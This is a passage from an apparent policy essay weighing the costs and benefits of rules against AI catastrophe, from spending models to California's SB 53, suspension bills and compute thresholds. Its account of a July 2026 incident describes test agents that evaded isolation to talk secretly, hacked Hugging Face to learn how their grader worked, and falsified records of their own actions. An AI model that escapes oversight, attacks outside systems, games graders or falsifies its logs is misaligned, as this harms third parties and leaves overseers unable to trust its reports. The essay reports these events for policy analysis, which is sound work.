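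Jones therefore builds a model in which spending works imperfectly. Extinction either happens or doesn't at the end of a period, normally ten years, and its probability depends on spending x:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75%. The model gives no weight to future generations. It also assumes that companies will build advanced AI. Other models, such as Jones's from 2024 and one from 2026 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, address when to delay or stop it.

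Jones finds that the best policy in the baseline case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0% to 2% and the share of that risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%. Average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. About 65% of the simulations justified spending at least 1%, while a third justified spending nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7%.

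These percentages seem too high even on Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that people in the baseline case would be willing to pay about 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, and it eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

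If the cost covers all ten years too, the first dollar of spending in the baseline case buys only about 42 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are probably too high as well.

The general argument still holds after the correction, because the baseline risk of 1% is low compared with researchers' estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If δ₀ is 5% and everything else stays the same, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk and how effectively spending reduces it, both of which Jones had to assume.

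### Shulman and Thornley on a government budget

Shulman and Thornley evaluate a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They project that it would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

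Their calculation has four steps:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
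4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package therefore passes by some margin. On these cautious assumptions, it would break even at a cut of about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect. At $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, a 0.5-point cut would bring benefits more than 20 times the costs.

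Most of this spending is not for AI. Of the roughly $320 billion that the chapter itemizes, about $300 billion is for biological threats, including a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, for research and for devising norms and policies. Under the chapter's cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would be justified if it cut the risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. This is a good argument for funding AI safety research, but much weaker support for restricting AI companies, since a restriction could cost far more than $10 billion and the chapter does not estimate what one would achieve.

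The justifiable cost also depends on who pays. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but it could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost, because people in all of them would be safer.

### Posner's method of working backwards

Posner used the same division to work backward from what a government already spends to the probability that would justify it. In *Catastrophe*, he applies cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and argues that all four deserve more attention than they get. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) is a critical review of the book.

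In a talk reported by Reason, Posner imagined a bioterrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million per life, the deaths would cost $700 trillion, and he added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. That spending would match the expected loss if the annual chance of an attack were 1 in 500,000 ($2 billion divided by $1 quadrillion). Posner thought the real chance was much higher.

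This is a useful way to expose an official who says a risk is serious but spends almost nothing on it. However, the implied probability is right only if the money removes the whole risk. If $2 billion a year removes a tenth of it, the spending breaks even at a probability of 1 in 50,000. The method also assumes that somebody set the budget by weighing costs and benefits, but the budget may just reflect what Congress was willing to pass that year.

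For AI, Shulman and Thornley mention a $20 million National Science Foundation program of safety research grants. If the loss to be prevented is the death of every American, $20 million corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 240 million. That figure is not a reliable guide to the government's opinion, because it ignores all other public and private spending on AI safety. But a government that took a 1% risk seriously and thought the research worked would clearly choose a larger program.

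### Nobody has measured the effect of a rule

All these calculations need an estimate of how much a rule or a given amount of spending lowers the probability of catastrophe. Nobody has measured this for extinction from AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could. To defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that their package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but the figure is still their judgment.

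Newer and more detailed models have the same limitation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies how AI companies could free up computing power for safety research, and describes its results as a scenario built from judgments about risk.

The risk of a pandemic, unlike that of an unprecedented event, can be estimated from history. Shulman and Thornley note that a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 has occurred about once a century, and that one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year. Small AI incidents may eventually provide a similar record, as companies and regulators count accidents and see whether a rule reduces them, but these harms justify the least spending. The evidence is weakest for the bottom row of the table,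 where the potential benefits are largest.

The break-even rule partly gets around the problem because it only requires judging whether a rule could plausibly reduce the risk by more than a given amount, rather than estimating the reduction itself. That works well when the required cut is, say, 10 percentage points, because it is often clear that a rule does much more or much less than that. But nobody can tell a cut of 1 in 15,000 from no effect, or from an equally small increase in risk. If a $320 billion rule lets a careless developer take the lead and this raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 15,000, the rule does another $320 billion of damage on top of its cost.

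The cost of a measure is also uncertain. At the official value of a life, $320 billion is equivalent to about 22,500 deaths. If a $320 billion rule also delayed medical advances that would have saved that many Americans, its total cost would be twice as high.

Judging each catastrophe separately also creates a problem. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) notes that deciding which of several possible catastrophes to avert is not straightforward. A society may be able to afford one measure costing 1% of output, but 1,000 such measures, one for each of Sunstein's possible catastrophes, would cost ten times a year's output.

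### The dismal theorem

As L grows, C/L shrinks. If someone counts future generations and decides that extinction is 1,000 times worse than the deaths of all living Americans, a measure costing 1% of output has to cut the risk by only 1 in 15 million. With a large enough L, almost any story about how a measure might help would justify it.

Weitzman's dismal theorem, a result about fat tails, takes this problem to its limit. It concerns how much the planet warms when the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Phillips-Robins explains that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a 90% chance of between two and five degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five. Warming above about six degrees is very unlikely if the probabilities follow a bell curve, but if they have a fat tail, there is more than a 1% chance of warming above ten degrees. Weitzman argued that scientists do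 not know which of these is correct.

The theorem combines a fat tail with the standard assumption that losing a dollar hurts more when you are poor. One common version of this assumption sets a person's welfare at −1/c, where c is consumption. Halving consumption then makes welfare twice as negative, and welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

A simplified example shows how the two combine. Suppose there is a one-half chance that consumption falls to one half of its normal level, a one-quarter chance that it falls to one quarter, a one-eighth chance that it falls to one eighth, and so on. Welfare in these cases is −2, −4, −8 and so on. Each case, multiplied by its probability, adds −1 to expected welfare, and there are infinitely many cases, so expected welfare is infinitely bad. If the probabilities instead start at three-quarters and shrink by a factor of four at each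 step, the terms are −1.5, −0.75, −0.375 and so on, which add up to −3. The theorem is about the first kind of case, in which outcomes get worse at least as fast as they get less likely. A society in that position should apparently give up almost everything to reduce the risk.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that people do not value safety this way. According to the journalist Ronald Bailey, Nordhaus showed that the theorem implies the world would pay $10 trillion to prevent a 1-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. Humanity actually spends perhaps $4 million a year on the asteroid risk.

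Actual spending is weak evidence of what people should spend. Posner also looked at actual spending on a catastrophe and concluded that the government was spending too little. But Nordhaus's example is convincing even without the $4 million figure. Spending $10 trillion to remove a 1-in-100-billion asteroid risk is absurd because it implies a loss of a trillion trillion dollars, about 200 million times the value of all American lives combined. With the finite loss of $4.9 quadrillion, removing that risk is worth about $49,000. Capping the loss at extinction removes the absurdity, though the amount worth spending still depends on the value an analyst gives extinction.

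Bailey also challenged people who rely on the theorem to explain why nobody has applied it to the chance that bad government policy will cause a civilization-wrecking catastrophe, and the economics website Econlib endorsed his challenge. If an unlimited loss is possible whether or not the government acts, the government can't use the theorem to decide what to do. The same problem arises with AI, because someone could imagine extinction after a government failed to restrict AI, or extinction in a pandemic that a forbidden AI would have stopped. If both losses are infinite, comparing them is meaningless.

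### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some skeptics would ignore any probability below a certain floor. A regulator could, for example, treat a risk of less than 1 in 100,000 as zero, however bad the outcome would be. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to round small and uncertain risks down to zero. A floor would exclude the asteroid example and most far-fetched stories about how the world might end.

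The main objection is that a floor forces people to reject an improvement somewhere. Phillips-Robins asks the reader to compare a policy that is certain to save one life with a policy that has a 99.999% chance of saving a million. The second is obviously better. A third policy, with a very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives, seems better still. After enough of these steps, the chance of success is as small as you like. Someone who rejects the final policy has to say which step was the mistake, even though each one looked like a good trade. Accepting every step is also unattractive, because it means betting everything on a tiny chance, which the floor was meant to prevent.

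Choosing where to set the floor is also hard. Phillips-Robins suggests people might accept a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear plant but not a 0.001% risk that a new pathogen escapes from a laboratory. The floor has to be lower for worse outcomes, and a regulator could set it sensibly only by doing the cost-benefit calculation that the floor was supposed to replace. A floor is easy to manipulate as well. If 20 companies each create a 1-in-200,000 risk, each is below a floor of 1 in 100,000, although together they create a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

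For frontier AI, it matters whether the floor applies to the risk or to the reduction in it. Many estimates of the risk are not tiny. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosophers Toby Ord, who estimates a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, and Joseph Carlsmith, who estimates more than 10% by 2070. Such estimates may be wrong, and Shulman and Thornley mention that slightly rewording a question in one earlier survey changed AI researchers' answers implausibly. But a 10% estimate would have to be more than 10,000 times too high for the risk to be below 1 in 100,000.

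A single measure would often reduce the risk by only a tiny amount. Requiring every measure to achieve some minimum reduction would be strange, because that rule would also exclude many ordinary precautions. Fastening a seat belt for a single trip lowers the chance of death very slightly, and people are still right to do it.

Phillips-Robins would rather discount weakly supported estimates than ignore small probabilities. In some statistical models, a policy's expected value falls as its claimed benefit rises, because the larger claim is so much harder to believe. A regulator who reasons this way would give little weight to a higher estimate of L.

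## Which targeted safeguards pass, and what do they cost?

The main targeted safeguards for frontier AI are published risk assessments, testing before release, outside audits, evaluators working inside the companies, incident reports, security for model weights, and a government power to suspend a dangerous model. Most of them cost far less than 1% of national output. It is less clear how much risk they remove, but an accident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence.

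### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI started experiments to test how well its models could hack into software. It used tens of thousands of AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages. It later let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked.

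The attack began on July 11 and wound down the next day. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI came forward days later, according to KQED.

The attack fell short of a catastrophe, even by California's low standard, but the agents escaped their developer's control and hacked a real company. More capable agents with a worse target could do far more damage. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot". A useful test of each safeguard is whether it would have prevented or limited this attack.

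### Published risk assessments

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights, and then follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model;
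- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- report critical safety incidents.

These duties guard against a company that never looks for a danger, or that finds one and misleads people about it. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, though some did so inconsistently. So for most of these companies, the law mainly makes it harder to stop.

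The law's main weakness is that each company sets its own standard. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company's lawyers have a reason to promise little. The law also doesn't forbid releasing a model whose risk assessment is alarming. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which these duties apply.

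Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law because it avoids rigid technical requirements and approvals before release. But it warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality if companies file them even when nothing has changed. The statute partly addresses this by letting companies propose another schedule. The summaries are still useful only if somebody in the Office of Emergency Services can understand and act on them.

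California also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, and their reports could expose a misleading assessment. In their Institute for Law & AI essay on radical optionality, Winter and Bullock point out that SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer in another role who came across a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and might not cover a report of a danger that involves no violation.

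SB 53 required OpenAI's framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. That at least obliged OpenAI to consider accidents like the one in July, though describing a control in the framework doesn't ensure that it works.

### Testing before release

Testing a model before release can show whether it would help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. The developer can then fix the problem or hold the model back. This testing mainly guards against misuse by outsiders.

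In the United States this testing is officially voluntary. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have since 2024 let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, expands the practice. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

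The order's test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking might not qualify. A few days after the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for broader testing as part of a wider policy plan. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he wanted mandatory testing by a qualified third party for dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

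Even after good tests, users may find a "jailbreak", a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. And testing before release would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during a test. One of the models involved was a version of GPT-5.6. Axios reported on July 8, the day OpenAI started the experiments, that the Trump administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. A review of whether the public can safely use a model doesn't necessarily cover what thousands of copies might do inside the company. To address that risk, somebody has to check models before heavy internal use and make sure the test environment is secure.

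### Audits and evaluators inside companies

An auditor checks whether a company's controls exist and work. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes a version of this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

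1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

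The design is sensible, and the first layer addresses the July accident almost directly. But the accord creates no legal duties, so nobody can enforce it against a company that hires a lenient auditor or drops the third layer next year. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

An audit of the test environment might have prevented the attack. OpenAI assumed that its agents could not communicate, but they shared software that was not designed to keep its users apart. A competent outsider could plausibly have found this by trying to break the isolation beforehand, though probably not by reading OpenAI's policies alone.

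An evaluator inside the company could also have had a chance to intervene, because the agents exchanged messages for more than two days before they attacked Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends placing CAISI staff in frontier AI companies so that the government knows about their major research projects, internal use of models and attitudes to risk.

METR's investigation gives some idea of what such evaluators can do. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The first sets of data had gaps, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied more data. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in METR's report.

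But OpenAI set the terms. It could remove any non-public information, and the investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or the company's plans for preventing another attack. METR also acknowledges that its staff knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Evaluators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that.

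Scale is also a problem. Nobody can read 70,000 messages as they arrive, and METR had to rely on AI agents for much of its analysis even though they were often unreliable. In about 7% of the records it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of what was recorded about their own actions. An on-site evaluator would need good automatic monitoring, and would need to know that the agents could not tamper with it.

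METR now wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedy would fix the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. That is too slow to stop an attack in progress, but the findings could help prevent another.

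### Incident reports

A report on an accident comes too late to prevent it, but it can warn other companies and show regulators which dangers are real. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, so the problem was not confined to one company.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

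- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

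The first three don't seem to fit what happened in July. At a state hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. IFP also thinks that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have forced OpenAI to disclose it. LawAI, however, calls the answer "far from clear" in a commentary.

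LawAI's caution seems reasonable because of the fourth category. Agents falsified records of their own work in an experiment that tested for hacking, not deception. But they were trying to fool a grader, and it is debatable whether that was deception "against the frontier developer" or showed a higher risk of catastrophe. A company that wanted to stay silent could have made a credible legal case for it.

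This gap is serious but easy to fix. A legislature could require a report whenever a model breaks into an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI now wants a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would shorten the deadline to 72 hours and require companies to state whether an incident involved internal use, but a shorter deadline wouldn't help if the definition still excluded the incident.

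### Security for model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its safeguards. The developer can't recall the stolen copy, and an order to suspend the model won't stop the thief from using it. Weight security therefore helps keep the other safeguards effective.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a standard. Winter and Bullock want the federal government to write detailed voluntary standards and make compliance a condition of grants and contracts, as the Defense Department already does with its cybersecurity program. They also think spy agencies should warn companies about foreign attempts to steal their weights. The companies have a commercial interest in guarding the weights, but they may lack the expertise to resist a foreign government.

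This kind of security doesn't help when a developer deliberately publishes its weights or when an ordinary customer misuses a model. It would also have done little in July, when the agents were already inside OpenAI's systems and OpenAI needed to contain its models as well as keep thieves out.

### Powers to suspend a model

Two bills introduced in Congress on July 23, 2026, would let the government order a company to suspend a dangerous model.

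| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| When | Catastrophic risk is imminent, even if nothing has happened yet | After a "covered incident" |
| What it can stop | Release, internal use and training | Release and perhaps internal use, but not training |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | No stated limit |
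| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $10 million a day, and possible prison for willful violations | Up to $20 million a day |
| Must companies prepare a way to shut models down? | Not explicitly | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act puts better limits on the secretary, who has to give reasons for an order, state what the company can do to get it lifted, and lift it once the danger has passed. The AI Kill Switch Act does more to ensure that an order can be carried out. It requires companies to be able to shut their systems down, since a shutdown order is useless otherwise, and it requires the government to check that they have obeyed.

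Neither bill would have helped much in July. The attack ended before the public heard about it, and the government can't suspend a model over an incident it doesn't know about. The AI Kill Switch Act also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, which might exempt the whole episode. Both bills would work better against a danger that lasts for weeks, such as a released model that turns out to give real help with biological weapons.

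The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk may be too broad for deciding when to shut down a major service. The Act borrows it almost word for word from SB 53, where it works well for deciding who must publish a report. Under this definition, the prospect of death or serious injury to 51 people in one incident could justify an order to suspend a model. At the official value of a life, 51 deaths are a loss of about $724 million, and suspending a model that millions of people and businesses depend on could cost more than that.

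### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The government has already suspended frontier models without either bill. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed his executive order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it couldn't reliably identify its users' nationalities.

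The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it was probably relying on export controls, which let the Commerce Department impose a license requirement by letter, without the usual public consultation. He considers the authority plausible for the weights but doubtful for remote use of a model, since using American software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export.

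The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that enabled a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about, and that other public models could find them too. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone.

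The order was meant to stop attackers, but it seems to have created a countervailing risk. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that it hurt people who defend computer systems. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government lifted the order after several weeks.

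At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is "voluntary" in name only, because every company saw what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished its model-testing framework in early August but did not publish it. In the October Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also calls the result de facto licensing and notes that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

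This was a poor use of a suspension power by the tests for a proportionate measure, even if the danger was real. The government published no threshold and did not show why it needed to cut off every foreign user. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the suspension the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and imposed only after release.

### What the safeguards cost

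Winter and Bullock argue that reporting rules impose almost no burden. Under a Biden-era proposal, they write, about five companies would each have had to email the Commerce Department once every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea during the public consultation, though some asked for changes. Winter and Bullock consider audits somewhat more burdensome but still fairly cheap. Their argument rests on how little the rules require. They do not estimate compliance costs or account for the work that goes into the risk assessment behind the email.

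Some other parts have firmer cost figures. METR took no payment for its investigation but used, by its own estimate, about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. IFP recommends that CAISI have 184 staff and a budget of at least $84 million a year.

For a rough total, suppose that SB 53's heavier duties apply to eight companies, the top of Brookings' range, and that each spends $10 million a year on reports, audits and evaluators. That second figure is invented, and probably generous for paperwork but perhaps not for thorough testing. Together with IFP's budget for CAISI, the cost is $164 million a year. The package would break even if it:

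- prevented one $1 billion incident about every six years;
- or cut the annual chance of an attack that kills 10,000 Americans by about 0.12 percentage points;
- or cut the annual chance of one that kills a million Americans by about 1 in 87,000.

The first is uncertain. The second seems plausible to anyone who thinks such attacks are a real possibility, and the third requires very little. Costs would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion for the larger catastrophes.

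The cost of delaying a release is harder to estimate. If a company earns $12 billion a year and a 30-day wait costs it a tenth of one month's revenue, it loses $100 million per release. Its customers also have to wait for the new model, which matters more if it is good at finding security flaws they need to fix. A mandatory wait therefore needs stronger evidence than a duty to report, though testers could reduce these losses by starting before the model is finished.

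IFP similarly wants policies that focus on serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, are worthwhile even if the feared risks never appear, don't disadvantage cautious companies or countries, and don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. The fourth condition usefully adds to the usual tests. A rule that penalizes companies for breaking their own promises can fail it, because the most careful company has promised the most.

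Winter and Bullock go further, arguing that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation because even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost many times over. That seems hasty, because the size of the effect matters and the same money might do more elsewhere. Their case for reporting and testing doesn't depend on this argument, since those measures are worth their cost on much more modest assumptions.

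### The case that they go too far

Thierer would limit the government's role mostly to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. He favors something close to the White House Accord, not a legal duty to admit auditors or wait for test results. The James Madison Institute also thinks voluntary testing is enough, and warns that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool.

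The best reply to Thierer is that learning from mistakes requires people to hear about them. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute prefers a case-based approach to AI regulation, which also requires regulators to know about the cases. In July the public learned about the most important case of the year because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. A narrow duty to report incidents would support trial and error without stopping anyone from building or releasing a model.

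The worry about political power is more serious. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, warned in 2023 that licensing powerful models would concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to build and use them. The Center for American Progress gives a partisan hypothetical in which a secret process grants the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The center, a critic of the Trump administration, does not claim that this has happened, but such favoritism would be hard to detect without public rules.

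The events of June support Howard's warning, but they also weaken the conclusion that Congress should stay out. The government gained this power without a licensing law, by stretching a statute written for other purposes. Repealing SB 53 or rejecting both suspension bills would leave that power in place. A law could instead require published criteria, written reasons, a time limit and prompt court review. The FRONTIER Act has some of these, and it would be the only way to suspend models over imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly provided otherwise. But it would prevent courts from blocking the first order, which can last 45 days, a long time for a company that has just released its main product.

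Winter and Bullock recognize that governments can abuse emergency powers, and they deliberately leave expanded ones out of their proposals. They think information-gathering and testing increase a government's ability to protect people while giving it much less power to abuse. This is a good reason to treat the safeguards differently. Reports, audits and weight security are justified on almost any reading of the catastrophe exception, but a power to suspend models is justified only if the law limits it carefully.

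### The case that they are too weak

Other critics want much more, such as a ban on some AI research or a licensing system like the one for new drugs, in which a company has to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. They can point out that most of these safeguards produce information, which protects people only if someone acts on it in time. The July attack took about two days, while SB 53 allows 15 days for a report. If the first uncontrollable system is capable enough, the harm may be irreversible by the time anyone reports it.

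Winter and Bullock reply that strict rules in democracies might not reduce overall risk, because research would continue in authoritarian states. They add that bans have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want them should support cheap safeguards in the meantime. The second point is persuasive within limits. Someone who thinks extinction is likely has even more reason to want audits and secure model weights, and would need much of the information these safeguards provide to enforce a stricter law.

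These safeguards may not be enough. Each depends on someone recognizing the danger while the developer or the government can still control the model, and that may not happen. In July, more than a thousand agents ran an unauthorized message board for days inside a leading AI company.

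## Can training compute pick out the systems that need rules?

Reports and audits cost little when only a handful of large companies have to provide them. Requiring them from everyone who trains a model, including a student whose small model recognizes birdsong, would cost far more and remove hardly any more risk. A proportionate rule therefore needs a trigger, a test that decides which developers or models it covers. The main frontier AI laws base this test on the amount of compute used in training.

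A trigger can err by covering harmless models or by missing dangerous ones, and which error is worse depends on what the law requires. An attack that kills 10,000 Americans is a loss of $142 billion at the official value of a life. If one developer's reports, audits and evaluators cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), covering one more developer is worthwhile when it cuts the annual chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 14,200. If the law instead imposed a delay that cost the developer $1 billion a year, the cut would have to be more than 1 in 142. A trigger that covers some harmless models can therefore be sensible for a reporting duty but unreasonable for a mandatory delay.

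### Why lawmakers chose compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, starts from scaling laws, which show that models make fewer errors in predicting unseen data when training compute increases, with data and model size to match. Practical abilities improve too, but less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and scores jumped when training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers may not know what a much larger model can do until they have built it, which is a reason to watch the largest training runs.

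Compute also has practical advantages. Nobody can train a model without it. A developer can estimate the amount before training, when there is no model to test, and can show records of it afterwards. Training a cutting-edge model costs millions of dollars and usually requires specialized chips, so a high threshold exempts academics and small companies.

The specific threshold of 10^26 FLOP has a weaker basis. The Biden administration first used it in a 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked. No model on the market had crossed the threshold at the time of the order, according to Maldonado (*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Center for Data Innovation). Ball and Ramakrishnan (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025) found nothing in the machine-learning literature to suggest that models above it are especially likely to be dangerous. Most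 supporters of California's SB 1047 defended the figure as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time, but they object to training compute because the same amount produces a much more capable model each year. A minimum drinking age is a crude proxy for maturity, but a more stable one, because 21-year-olds are about as mature this year as they were last year.

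### The thresholds in force

| Law | Trigger | What crossing it brings |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | A presumption that the model poses "systemic risk", with duties to evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Disclosure and incident reports; for large developers, also a published safety framework and risk assessments |
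| New York RAISE Act, after its March 2026 amendments | California's definition | A safety framework, disclosure and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | California's definition | A safety framework, disclosure and incident reports |

The three state laws are similar in substance as well as in their triggers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would use the same definition.

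New York's law originally differed more. Maldonado explains that it set a floor of $100 million in compute costs and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output. The March amendments removed both provisions.

The European threshold is ten times lower but more flexible. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. It can also change the threshold without new legislation, and the Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. SB 53 only requires the state to reassess its definition every year. The European trigger is clearly better on the last of the five tests for a proportionate measure, whether officials can revise it as evidence arrives.

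### What counts as training?

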